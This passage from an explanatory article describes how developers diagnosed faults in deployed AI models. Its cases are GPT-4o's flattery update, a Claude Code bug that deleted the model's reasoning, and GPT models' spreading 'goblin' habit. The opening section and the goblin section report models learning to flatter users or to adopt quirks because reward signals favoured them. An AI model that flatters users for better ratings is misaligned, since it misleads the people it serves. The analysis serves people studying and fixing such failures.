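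A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favors the frank answer. If user ratings make up 30 percent of the total, the scores become

frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

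Training now slightly favors flattery, even though the main signal still counts for more than twice as much.

The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery earns better ratings, the same bias can affect both the training and the test.

OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but not conclusive. The company had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Such tests can miss a fault that appears only when several changes act together.

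Comparing the updated servers with each other would have revealed nothing, because they all ran the same weights. Comparing the new model with the old one would have shown many differences, but OpenAI had made the update to change the model's answers. Someone had to judge the answers against the intended behavior to identify the harmful differences.

### Rollback without a diagnosis

Engineers can restore an earlier version of a model, known as a rollback, before they know what caused a fault, which is also the main advantage of a spacecraft's safe mode. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o first and investigated the training afterwards. Anthropic reversed its change to token selection for Sonnet 4 even though it never managed to reproduce the bug on that model.

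A rollback brings back any faults in the earlier version and removes any improvements in the update, such as the fresher data OpenAI had tried to add to GPT-4o. It can show that the cause of a problem lies somewhere in the update, but not which change is responsible. When several faults overlap, complaints may continue after a correct rollback, so engineers can mistakenly conclude that they reversed the wrong change.

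### Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic described another case in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time it could immediately rule out the servers that run the model, but three changes to the software around the model had made Claude Code worse. In one, on March 4, the company deliberately traded some reasoning for speed by lowering the default amount, which it reversed on April 7 after complaints. In another, on April 16, it instructed the model to write less, and it withdrew that instruction four days later.

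The remaining change, on March 26, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save computation. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model continued to work, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

This is a system fault because the weights can process the remaining text correctly on every chip, but another part of the system has removed text the model needs. A comparison across hardware would miss the fault. A check on the data passed between the parts could detect it, for example by verifying that after reasoning is deleted following a break, nothing more is deleted on the next turn.

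Anthropic took 15 days to fix this bug, including more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Many of its employees were using a different version of the software, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. As in 2025, separate problems that affected different users at different times looked like general deterioration. Ruling out a whole layer at once helped, but the rest of the diagnosis was still slow.

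The company found the effect of the instruction to write less by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop that had not appeared in the narrower set used before release. This method isolates a cause without a description of the model's internal parts, because the lines of a prompt are easy to list and remove.

Outside users also had useful evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match those in Anthropic's account, though the account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

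### Tracing goblins to a reward signal

A developer can sometimes isolate a training fault without looking inside the model, as OpenAI did with a less serious fault. Successive GPT models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It rose further with GPT-5.4.

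OpenAI found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high in that personality as elsewhere. This narrowed the search for the cause to that personality's training. The company then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

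The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. Mentions in those answers grew during training at nearly the same relative rate, even though the reward applied only to Nerdy answers. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training data strengthened the habit further.

OpenAI could list and compare parts such as personalities, reward signals and datasets here, rather than layers or learned features, so it had specific things to change. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. Because it made the last two changes together, its account doesn't show how much each contributed.

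OpenAI could not fix the habit by reversing a single bad update, because it had grown over several model generations. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed the goblins. The company added an instruction to suppress them, which reduces the symptom but leaves the trained habit in the weights.
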